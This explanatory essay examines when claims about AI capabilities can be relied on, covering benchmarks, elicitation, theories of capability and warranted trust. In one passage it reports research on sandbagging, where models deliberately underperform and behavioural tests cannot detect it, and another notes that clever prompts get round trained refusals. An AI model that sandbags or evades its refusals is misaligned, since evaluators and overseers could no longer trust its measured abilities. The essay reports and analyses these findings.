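# When to rely on claims about what AI models can do

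## Relying on what is said about an AI model

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do, usually does, always does or cannot do some kind of task. "This model fixes four out of five software bugs" and "AI cannot diagnose patients" are both capability claims. Companies buy products based on such claims, regulators build them into rules, and scientists cite them in papers. Most of these people did not run the tests behind the claim and could not easily run them now, so they depend on how well someone else did the testing and how accurately the result was passed on.

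### Models, benchmarks and configurations

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by hand as in an ordinary program. The best-known kind, the large language model, takes in text and produces text. Engineers can give such a model tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files, and let it work through a long job. The model then serves as an AI agent, which the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) defines as software that makes and carries out its own plans without a person directing each step.

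A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and gives two examples of their influence on funding. In 1987, a benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading speech-recognition AI could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, helped end that shortage.

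*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a benchmark's task, test dataset and metric. The task is a kind of problem. The test dataset holds the particular problems and usually the answers that the testers want. The metric is the formula that turns a system's answers into a number, which is the score. If a benchmark has 500 problems and a model scores 80%, then 400 of them counted as solved under that formula. Anything further, such as "the model is a good programmer", is an inference from the score.

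The score also depends on the configuration tested, meaning the exact model version, settings, tools and surrounding software. Carro and colleagues' framework also covers the computing budget and how the tester accessed the model, since a consumer app and a direct connection for programmers can behave differently. A question like "how good is this model at command-line work?" has no single answer until someone specifies the configuration. In 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for the public. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), both scored 85.0 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, because Fable 5's safety filter sometimes interrupted a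 task and handed the rest to an older model.

### From a test to a decision

A claim usually starts with the developer, the company that trained the model. Its staff choose the benchmarks, set the configuration and work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, settings or further training to get the model's best performance. At this stage somebody knows nearly everything that matters, including how many attempts the model had at each task, which tools it had and which results the team left out.

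A release announcement has room for only part of the detail behind a claim. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that its automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. It referred readers to the system card, a much longer technical document, for the method. Anthropic then extended the finding to Fable 5, reasoning that the two are the same underlying model. That may hold for deception, but the same reasoning would be wrong for command-line work, where the two models' scores differ by 3.7 points.

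Leaderboards, which rank models by their results, take scores from announcements and tend to leave out the configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual entry as just a model, a benchmark and a number, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". That figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced portion of MATH-500, one of a family of benchmarks that share the name MATH. Across roughly 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

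Doubts about the benchmark itself also often fail to reach the people who rely on its scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that AI companies promote new models with the same coding scores that their customers use to choose tools. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, one of the main coding benchmarks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, so a firm that used its ranking to choose a coding assistant in 2025 relied on a test that was soon withdrawn. Ganhotra treats the retirement as the most visible case of wider problems with such tests, including wrong answers in the answer key and contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

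Academic papers can obscure which system their findings apply to. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general, although the studies tested particular models. Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. This setting can change results a great deal, but only 2.2% of abstracts about such models disclose whether it was on. The figure for full texts is 21.2%, but few busy readers read that far.

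The same audit found that the median paper had tested a model almost a generation behind the best one available at the time. The size of that gap is uncertain, because most papers do not give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume one. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a usable capability rating, the gap was about a third as large. Leaving out a qualifier, such as which model was tested, can make AI look worse than it is as easily as better. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study of GPT-4o mini, a small and ageing model, with reasoning off, no tools and no web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the report cannot tell which model was tested or under what conditions.

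Press reports lack whatever information was left out at earlier steps, and they have little space for detail. When The Decoder, a news site, covered the release of Fable 5, it reported that the model had scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, compared with 69.2 percent for Anthropic's previous model. That sentence is accurate, but it leaves out how many tries the model had and what software it was run with.

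A better-documented case concerns METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR publishes a chart of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that the chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. In a January 2026 note, one of the measure's main designers explained how people misread it (METR, 2026). METR had put the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This means the model had a 50% chance of completing a task of that length. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, or that a manager can hand it any shorter job, and some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them makes sense. The estimate was also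 uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR published this range with the estimate, but readers ignored it. The tasks were mostly software and research work, and time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

A decision to buy or license an AI model doesn't show the uncertainty in the test results behind it. Carro and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several of its key provisions. Fernandez-Llorca (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and found that people place disproportionate trust in them just as their role in regulation grows. When buyers make a decision, they can most easily overlook the difference between the test and their own work. The World Economic Forum article describes controlled tests of a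 system for handling supplier invoices, in which the most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst.

Claims plausibly lose their qualifiers steadily from the first step to the last, but the evidence above covers only single steps and comes from different claims. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) proposes this steady loss as a hypothesis and says that testing it would require comparing successive documents about the same result, paragraph by paragraph.

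### Who makes the claims, and who has to act on them

Developers make claims about their models, and vendors make claims about their products, which are often built on a model that another company trained. Researchers publish findings, and specialist evaluators such as METR run their own tests. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

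A system's own output can also include claims about its performance. An agent may finish a job with the line "I checked every page and found no errors", and the user may have no other evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. The answer invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of them and gave a web address in 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7%, but the true rate of checking may be higher because the logs do not record what users looked up elsewhere.

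Purchasing managers, regulators, doctors, journalists and ordinary users seldom have a second opinion to consult about an AI model. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Professional testers can also struggle to check what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

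*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many prominent benchmarks serve only to mislead the public into thinking AI is becoming human-like and to shut out users, policymakers and journalists by making the subject look too hard for them to understand. The complaint about shutting people out has some force, given how little outsiders can check, but the complaint about misleading the public goes too far. One of the paper's examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Its makers wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions". Readers who keep that plainly stated limit in mind learn something true from the results.

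People can act on a claim without believing it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting its advice. They note that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that saving time is reason enough for many people to rely on a system.

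Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a road that closed last week. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one, as when the driver ignores the app's correct warning of a traffic jam and loses an hour. The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, so the patient gets the care that was available before the chatbot, but a worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose.

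### A firm and a contract-review agent

The following example, including its figures, is invented and shows the same imbalance. A vendor offers a firm an AI agent that reads contracts and reports any standard clause that is missing, such as a cap on liability or a right to terminate. The vendor advertises the agent as "95% accurate". The firm's own staff currently do this work, so each contract the agent reviews correctly would save 100 dollars of their time. Each missing clause the agent overlooks would cost the firm 5,000 dollars, as much as fifty correct reviews would save.

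Before signing, the firm's managers would need to find out what the vendor means by 95 percent. It could mean that the agent gave the right verdict on 95 of every 100 contracts, or that it found 95 of every 100 missing clauses, and an agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The managers would also need to know how closely the test resembled the firm's work. The vendor may have tested the agent on short, cleanly typed agreements, while the firm's files are full of scanned pages and amendments that refer to other amendments. At fifty to one, a few percentage points decide whether the purchase pays, so it matters how often the agent would fail on those files in the configuration the firm would buy. Failures may also be hard to notice, because a report that wrongly calls a contract complete looks exactly like a correct one. If nobody reads the contract again, the firm may not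 learn of the missing clause until it needs it years later.

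## What a capability claim asserts

The vendor's "95% accurate" is a shortened claim. The full version has six blanks:

> System S, in configuration K, succeeds on tasks drawn from D at rate r or better, as judged by J, at date t.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla et al., 2024) proposes a similar template for measurements: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The population corresponds to D, and the paper shows why it matters with the example of a search assistant that sometimes produces stereotypes. If the developers want to know how often this happens in ordinary use, but take their sample from testers who were trying to provoke it, they will vastly overestimate the rate. The form above also has blanks for the configuration, the judge and the date, because a buyer has to work out whether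 an old result applies to the product now on sale.

| Blank | What the vendor supplies | What stays empty |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system | The product's name | The version, and the model underneath it |
| K, the configuration | Nothing | Settings, tools, how the agent reads scanned pages |
| D, the tasks | "Contracts" | Their length and type, and how many lacked a clause |
| r, the rate | 95% | Whether this counts contracts or missing clauses |
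| J, the judge | Nothing | A lawyer, an answer key or another AI model |
| t, the date | Nothing | When the test took place, and what has changed since |

Even a product that is 95% accurate could be useless. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 contracts in the vendor's test lacked a clause. An agent that called every contract complete would be right about the other 950, so it would be 95% accurate without finding any of the missing clauses. At the firm's prices, the 950 correct reviews would save 95,000 dollars and the 50 overlooked clauses would cost 250,000. Accuracy is often misleading in the same way for algorithms that detect rare diseases, as Jo and Wilson (2026) mention in *Position*.

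The judge and the date can change the conclusion. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task after an update. The update had made a superficial change to the format of the model's code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

### Can, usually does, always does, cannot

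"The agent can find a missing liability cap" asserts that the agent succeeds in at least one configuration, so one success proves it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such successes a lower bound, since the system can do at least this much. But a success can also be luck. A program that picks words at random will eventually produce any correct answer without having any legal skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a task. Below a tiny value, the task counts as impossible for the model, and above a higher one, the model counts as reliably capable. A correct answer from a model between the two may be a lucky guess. How high the upper threshold should be depends on the use. A buyer wants it high, while someone worried about hate speech may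 care about a single instance.

A "usually does" claim specifies the configuration and gives a value for r. The evidence for it is the success rate in that configuration on a random sample of tasks from D. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real work doesn't come from a standard set, so any wider conclusion depends on construct validity, the degree to which the score supports that conclusion. A single failure is weak evidence against the claim. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that one failed item may result from random variation in the output, an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer.

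"Always does" covers every task in D, so one genuine failure refutes it. Successes can prove it only if D is small enough to test completely and the system gives the same answer every time. Otherwise, testing can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and how low that bound is depends on the number of trials.

Saying that a model "cannot" do a task means that it fails in every configuration, including those nobody has tried. One success refutes this claim, and no finite number of failures proves it. People easily slip from "it did not" to "it cannot" because the two sound so similar, but "it did not" covers only the configuration that was tested.

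### A capability as success when trying

If a lucky success is not enough to show that a model "can" do a task, a definition of capability has to distinguish ability from luck. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They argue for this from three requirements, using the example of Kevin, an imaginary man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

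The first requirement is reliability. If Kevin judges one vase correctly he may have guessed, so a tester would hand him many.

Harding and Sharadin then separate competence from performance, a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a given occasion. Kevin may fail in a badly lit room but still have the skill. Conditions affect language models' performance too. Showing a model a few worked examples, or telling it to reason step by step, improves its results on many tasks without changing the model. Together, these two requirements give what Harding and Sharadin take to be the working definition among AI researchers: a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it does so reliably.

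They think this definition is still too broad, because success can be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised these vases with their labels, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the fakes. Both happen with language models. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects, so its good answers on that dataset were weak evidence that it could reason about causes. An older model, BERT, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking whether the two sentences shared words. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples where these shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

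Harding and Sharadin add a requirement to exclude coincidences. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was attempting the task. Their procedure for testing this is to generate many problems, run the model on them under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. They warn that the verdict weakens as testers discard more outputs.

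### Hard cases for this account

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether a model is "trying" to do a task, which does not assume that the model has a will. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the tester alters something relevant to the task and stays the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. A model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 should give a different answer for 24 + 34, and the same answer when the question uses the word "plus". A model that the user has told to answer 57 to every question will fail the first check. A buyer could test the contract agent in a similar way. Deleting the liability cap from a contract should change the agent's report, and changing the names of the parties should not.

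The test's inventors acknowledge its limits. It cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. It also requires harmless changes to the input, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change is relevant. In those cases researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

Another difficulty arises when a skill appears only after further training. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new model, so strictly speaking the old one lacked the skill. They add that if very little training was enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the skill, and they suggest that the computing power needed to bring it out could measure how inaccessible it was. That seems right, but it makes having a skill a matter of degree, with no obvious cutoff. Reporting how much training the skill took is more informative than a yes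 or no.

Refusals are a harder case. Developers often train a model on human ratings until it declines harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often the model tries, without changing what happens when it does. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the refusals and that cleverly worded prompts get round them. An external filter that blocks the output also leaves the model's ability intact. But the model and a perfect filter together lack that ability, so the answer depends on whether S stands for the model alone or for the two together.

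If training were so thorough that no prompt could ever make the model try a task, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Philosophers have long raised this kind of objection to similar accounts of human ability. To fix the account, Harding and Sharadin require that some action actually open to the model would lead to success, and they suggest measuring how open an action is by how probable it is. This solves the problem but makes ability depend partly on what the model is likely to do, and the distinction between competence and performance was supposed to keep those separate.

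That distinction also affects how to compare models. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical prompts can be unfair because they may suit one model and hamper another, so a comparison of competence should give each model its best conditions. The firm buying a contract agent instead needs to know how the agent performs in the one configuration it will use. Some of the coincidences that trouble philosophers need not concern the firm, just as an auction house can safely employ Kevin if it sells only vases he has memorised.

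### The theory behind a score

Harding and Sharadin offer a theory of what a capability is. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on some such theory, usually without stating it. Most AI benchmarks average the right and wrong answers. This matches classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats a score as true ability plus random error:

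score = θ + ε

Here θ is the ability and ε is an error that averages to zero. Item response theory, which underlies many modern adaptive exams, also accounts for each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Under that theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. Other theories split ability into several skills and estimate each one.

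All of them treat errors as random, which is reasonable for people. Jo and Wilson argue that the errors of AI models often depend systematically on things like wording, so they add a term:

score on question i = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The wording of the question is xᵢ, and s(xᵢ) is how much that wording raises or lowers the score. A benchmark normally words each question only one way, and the same few people often write all the questions, so there is little reason to expect these shifts to cancel out.

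To measure these shifts, Jo and Wilson ran seven small, openly available models on eight tasks, such as picking the word that rhymes, spotting sarcasm and judging whether an argument is valid. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average over 20 rewordings of each question, and also shuffled the answer options where there were any. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, by as much as 15 percentage points. On a task about causation, two models each outscored a larger model from the same family on the original questions but scored lower than it on the reworded ones.

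The choice of theory also affected the ability estimates. One model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at a word-category task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. In another analysis, when Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to the list of skills, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly because some of the wrong film recommendations now counted as gaps in world knowledge.

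These figures come from models with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shifts were generally smaller, from zero to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. The average across rewordings is not the true score either, because nobody knows how users would word the questions. Jo and Wilson also discuss the objection that benchmarks are only rough tools for engineers who need quick feedback. They accept that use but reply that the hidden assumptions cause harm when someone repeats the score elsewhere. An advertisement for a contract-review agent would be one such case.

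### Why claims of inability are fragile

A wrong assumption about elicitation can hide a skill from the results entirely, a larger error than the 15 points that a wrong assumption about wording might take off a model's score. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory bug. When a later project, Naptime, put different software around the same model, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The difference between what a test shows and what better elicitation would show is often called the elicitation gap. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which elicitation made a much larger difference than the choice of model version on some agent tasks.

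A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When it came out in early 2026, people could solve every game, but The Decoder reported that no leading AI model had reached 1%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, traced low scores to the models' reasoning. For example, Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories of a game and carried them into the next level.

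OpenAI then looked into why its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes running the model with software that kept its earlier reasoning available and condensed the record of a long session. With these two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

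OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and scores from its own software can't be compared with competitors' scores on the official software. The experiment also does not show that ARC Prize misread the older models. But one success is enough to refute a claim that a model "cannot" do something, and the model in this experiment was unchanged. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed systems with custom software that scored 99 to 100% on the public demonstration games, although their builders could study those games beforehand. Claims of inability also go out of date. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, a later model, generally plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works.

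Even if every tester were skilled, limited effort would undermine claims of inability because, as Barnett and Thiergart say, there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's best. The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to approximately imitate a weaker model's abilities. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it happens without such training. Mahran also proves that no test of behaviour alone can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Inferring inability from behaviour therefore requires assuming that the model was not sandbagging.

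Failed attempts to elicit a capability can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart, who emphasize the limits of testing, accept that a bounded claim can work for misuse by people, where the risk depends on what an attacker could get out of the model. If evaluators with more skill, better tools and more access than any likely attacker still fail, the model probably adds little to the danger. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and the argument no longer holds if someone steals the model and can work on it freely. They also do not extend it to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found.

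The firm needs much less to make its decision. If a consultant says that "AI cannot review scanned contracts", the managers can't tell what the claim is based on. Suppose the consultant says instead that two engineers spent a week testing the agent's current version with four prompts and two text-recognition tools, and it never reviewed more than 60 of 100 scanned contracts correctly. The managers then have a good reason not to buy the agent for scanned files this year, and they know what to try again when the next version comes out.

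## When reliance is warranted

Even if the vendor explains exactly what "95% accurate" means, the firm's managers still have to decide whether to act on the agent's reports. A true claim can be too weak to support a particular use, and people can also rely on a good system for bad reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives an account of trust that helps separate these two problems.

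### Vulnerability, contract and warrant

Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts an AI model when they believe it will do what it is supposed to do and accept the risk of harm if it does not. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score is vulnerable because a wrong score may lead to a default, but the officer must also see a default as both possible and unwelcome. Someone who already knows the answer to a question risks nothing by asking a model, so they are not trusting it. This definition excludes a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets used to study explanations of AI output and judged that only two or three involved enough work and risk for trust to be relevant.

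They use "contract" to mean whatever the user trusts the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A contract can concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups, and it includes the context of use. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts a word processor with simple documents, expects it to crash on long ones, and becomes wary of many functions again after every upgrade. It isn't useful to ask whether Hoffman trusts the software without saying what he would trust it to do.

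Trust that a model is correct can depend on knowing when it is right, as well as how often. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. If its errors fall mostly on one identifiable group of applicants, a loan officer who knows this can anticipate when the model will be right and rely on it for the other applicants, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

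A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust belongs to the user and trustworthiness to the system, and either can exist without the other. A user's trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface looks polished. This user will often be right, since projects with large budgets tend to produce both good models and good interfaces. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the developers put a worse model behind the same interface.

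The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, change the model's actual trustworthiness, and measure trust again. They might handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The firm could try this during a trial by deliberately leaving clauses out of some of the agent's reports, as if the agent had overlooked them. If the staff who work with those reports rate the agent as highly as before, their trust rests on something other than its performance. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for such tests are underdeveloped.

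Warranted trust can come from the system's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare the first kind to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. It requires the user to understand how the model actually reached its answer, and that process has to match the user's idea of how to reach such an answer. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, a manager who does not know how lawyers review contracts gains little from even a perfectly clear explanation of how an AI agent reviews them.

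Observed behaviour is more like a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. It may come from test sets, results in use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Such evidence warrants trust only if the evaluation is trustworthy. The test cases must resemble those the user will face, conditions must not change much between testing and use, and the score must measure whether the system fulfils the contract in question. Like most buyers of AI products, the firm has only this kind of evidence about the agent.

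### Warranted trust, calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Researchers use many terms for well-placed trust and often confuse them. Warranted trust, calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, for example, are different concepts. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

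Whether trust is warranted depends on what causes it, which is a separate question from whether it is calibrated. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of how people use autopilots, factory controls and similar machines, calls trust calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

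Appropriate reliance concerns behaviour in individual cases. Raees and Papangelis define it as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Trust influences this behaviour but does not determine it. For example, Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but do not have time to switch it on.

Suppose a lawyer trusts an excellent contract-review tool only because a famous company makes it. Her trust may be calibrated, meaning it is as high as the tool deserves, but it is unwarranted because she would trust a poor tool from the same company just as much. She will come to no harm as long as the tool stays good. Jacovi and colleagues, however, treat trust in a developer as trust in people, to which their definition of warrant does not apply. If a company would lose its reputation by selling bad tools, buyers have some evidence that its tools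 are good. But that evidence is about the company's products in general, and buyers can infer little from it about how one tool handles scanned amendments.

Trust can also be excessive even when a system's trustworthiness causes it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a physician who stops checking a medical AI's results because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. They count this trust as warranted because a real change in the system caused it, but the physician now trusts the system too much.

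Suppose the firm has used the agent for a year and found it right on 99% of contracts. The vendor then replaces the underlying model without telling anyone, and the new one is right on 90%. The managers' trust was warranted and calibrated before the change but is now much too high, although nobody at the firm has reasoned badly. Jacovi and colleagues require only that a change in the system could in theory change the user's trust, and they do not say how soon. The delay would hardly matter if the errors came to light within days, but an overlooked clause may stay hidden for years, and until then the managers' trust responds to the agent's quality no better than the lawyer's does. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which means that trust changes as the machine's abilities change. Users can achieve it only if they learn of the changes, for example through version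 notices or regular retesting.

In the last case, a user receives 1,000 answers from a tool that she knows is right 90% of the time. She therefore accepts 900 of them, chosen at random, and rejects the other 100.

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 810 | 90 |
| User rejects | 90 | 10 |

Her overall acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy, yet she accepts a wrong answer in 9% of cases and rejects a right one in another 9%. If she had accepted everything, she would have made 100 mistakes instead of 180. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance either, because a user who accepts everything is merely complying. Their definition is fair, but researchers apply it afterwards, when they know which answers were right. At the time, the user has only probabilities. If she cannot tell good answers from bad ones, accepting all of them may be her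 best policy, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

### A threshold for relying without checking

Let p be the probability that an answer is right. Let B be the benefit of accepting a right answer and C the cost of accepting a wrong one, both compared with doing the work by hand. The expected gain from accepting an answer without checking it is

> pB − (1 − p)C

and this is positive when

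> p > C / (B + C)

If a mistake costs as much as a success saves, the threshold is 50%. For the firm, a correct review saves 100 dollars and an overlooked clause costs 5,000, so the threshold is 5,000/5,100, or about 98.0%. Even if the vendor's 95% figure holds for the firm's own contracts, using the agent unchecked would lose the firm an average of 155 dollars per contract. At 99%, the firm would gain an average of 49 dollars per contract. At 95%, the firm would gain only if an overlooked clause cost less than 1,900 dollars.

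The 98% figure assumes that the firm's staff never overlook a clause. If they overlooked a clause in 3 of every 100 contracts, the threshold would fall to about 95.1%, and a 95% agent would almost break even. So the managers need to know the agent's error rate and also their staff's, which few firms measure. The calculation also treats every wrong verdict as an overlooked clause, although a false alarm might take only a few minutes of a lawyer's time. But the formula uses averages, so a firm that a single bad contract could ruin should demand more than 98%.

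The p in the formula is also the probability that the particular answer is right, given what the user knows about it, and this can differ a great deal from the average. Suppose that 80% of the firm's contracts are typed and 20% are scanned, and that the agent is right on 99% of the typed ones and 79% of the scanned ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which is too low for unchecked use. But the firm could let the agent review only the typed contracts unchecked, gaining 49 dollars on each, and keep its staff on the scanned ones, where unchecked use would lose 971 dollars per contract. Lee and See use the term "functionally specific" for trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions in this way.

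This policy works only if the next typed contract resembles the ones used to measure the 99%. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the managers can know that without knowing how the agent works.

### Can a good record justify relying on an opaque system?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person when that person does not know every element relevant to justifying its result. Large computations are opaque to everyone because no one could follow all their steps. If justification requires following every step, nobody is justified in believing the results of such computations.

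Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject that requirement for computer simulations. They defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which adapts the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine, which a drinker can rely on without knowing how it works. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine than if it was a fluke from a bad one.

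The reasons for thinking a simulation reliable can therefore come from outside it. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether different models of the same thing lead to the same result;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
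- the knowledge of experts.

They are stricter than Goldman on one point. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, but they also want researchers to have reasons to trust the methods that established its reliability. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Critics focus on a condition in the espresso argument, that past success makes future success likely only in a similar situation. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) argues that with deep learning, the method behind most current AI, a record of success cannot establish that similarity. Scientists normally test a model on examples held back from its training, which come from the same source as the training data. Many different models can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also individually rare but common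 in total, so even a large test misses most kinds of them. If scientists could see what each model had learned, they could discard the ones that had learned the wrong thing. But the models are opaque, so scientists can rarely say under what conditions a model will fail.

A mercury thermometer, by contrast, works through a known physical process. People who understand that process know not to use the thermometer at temperatures where mercury freezes, even if they have never seen one fail. Duede concludes that a track record alone cannot be what justifies scientists in depending on deep learning, and that philosophers have yet to work out what does. Duede does not conclude that deep learning is unreliable or that scientists are wrong to depend on it.

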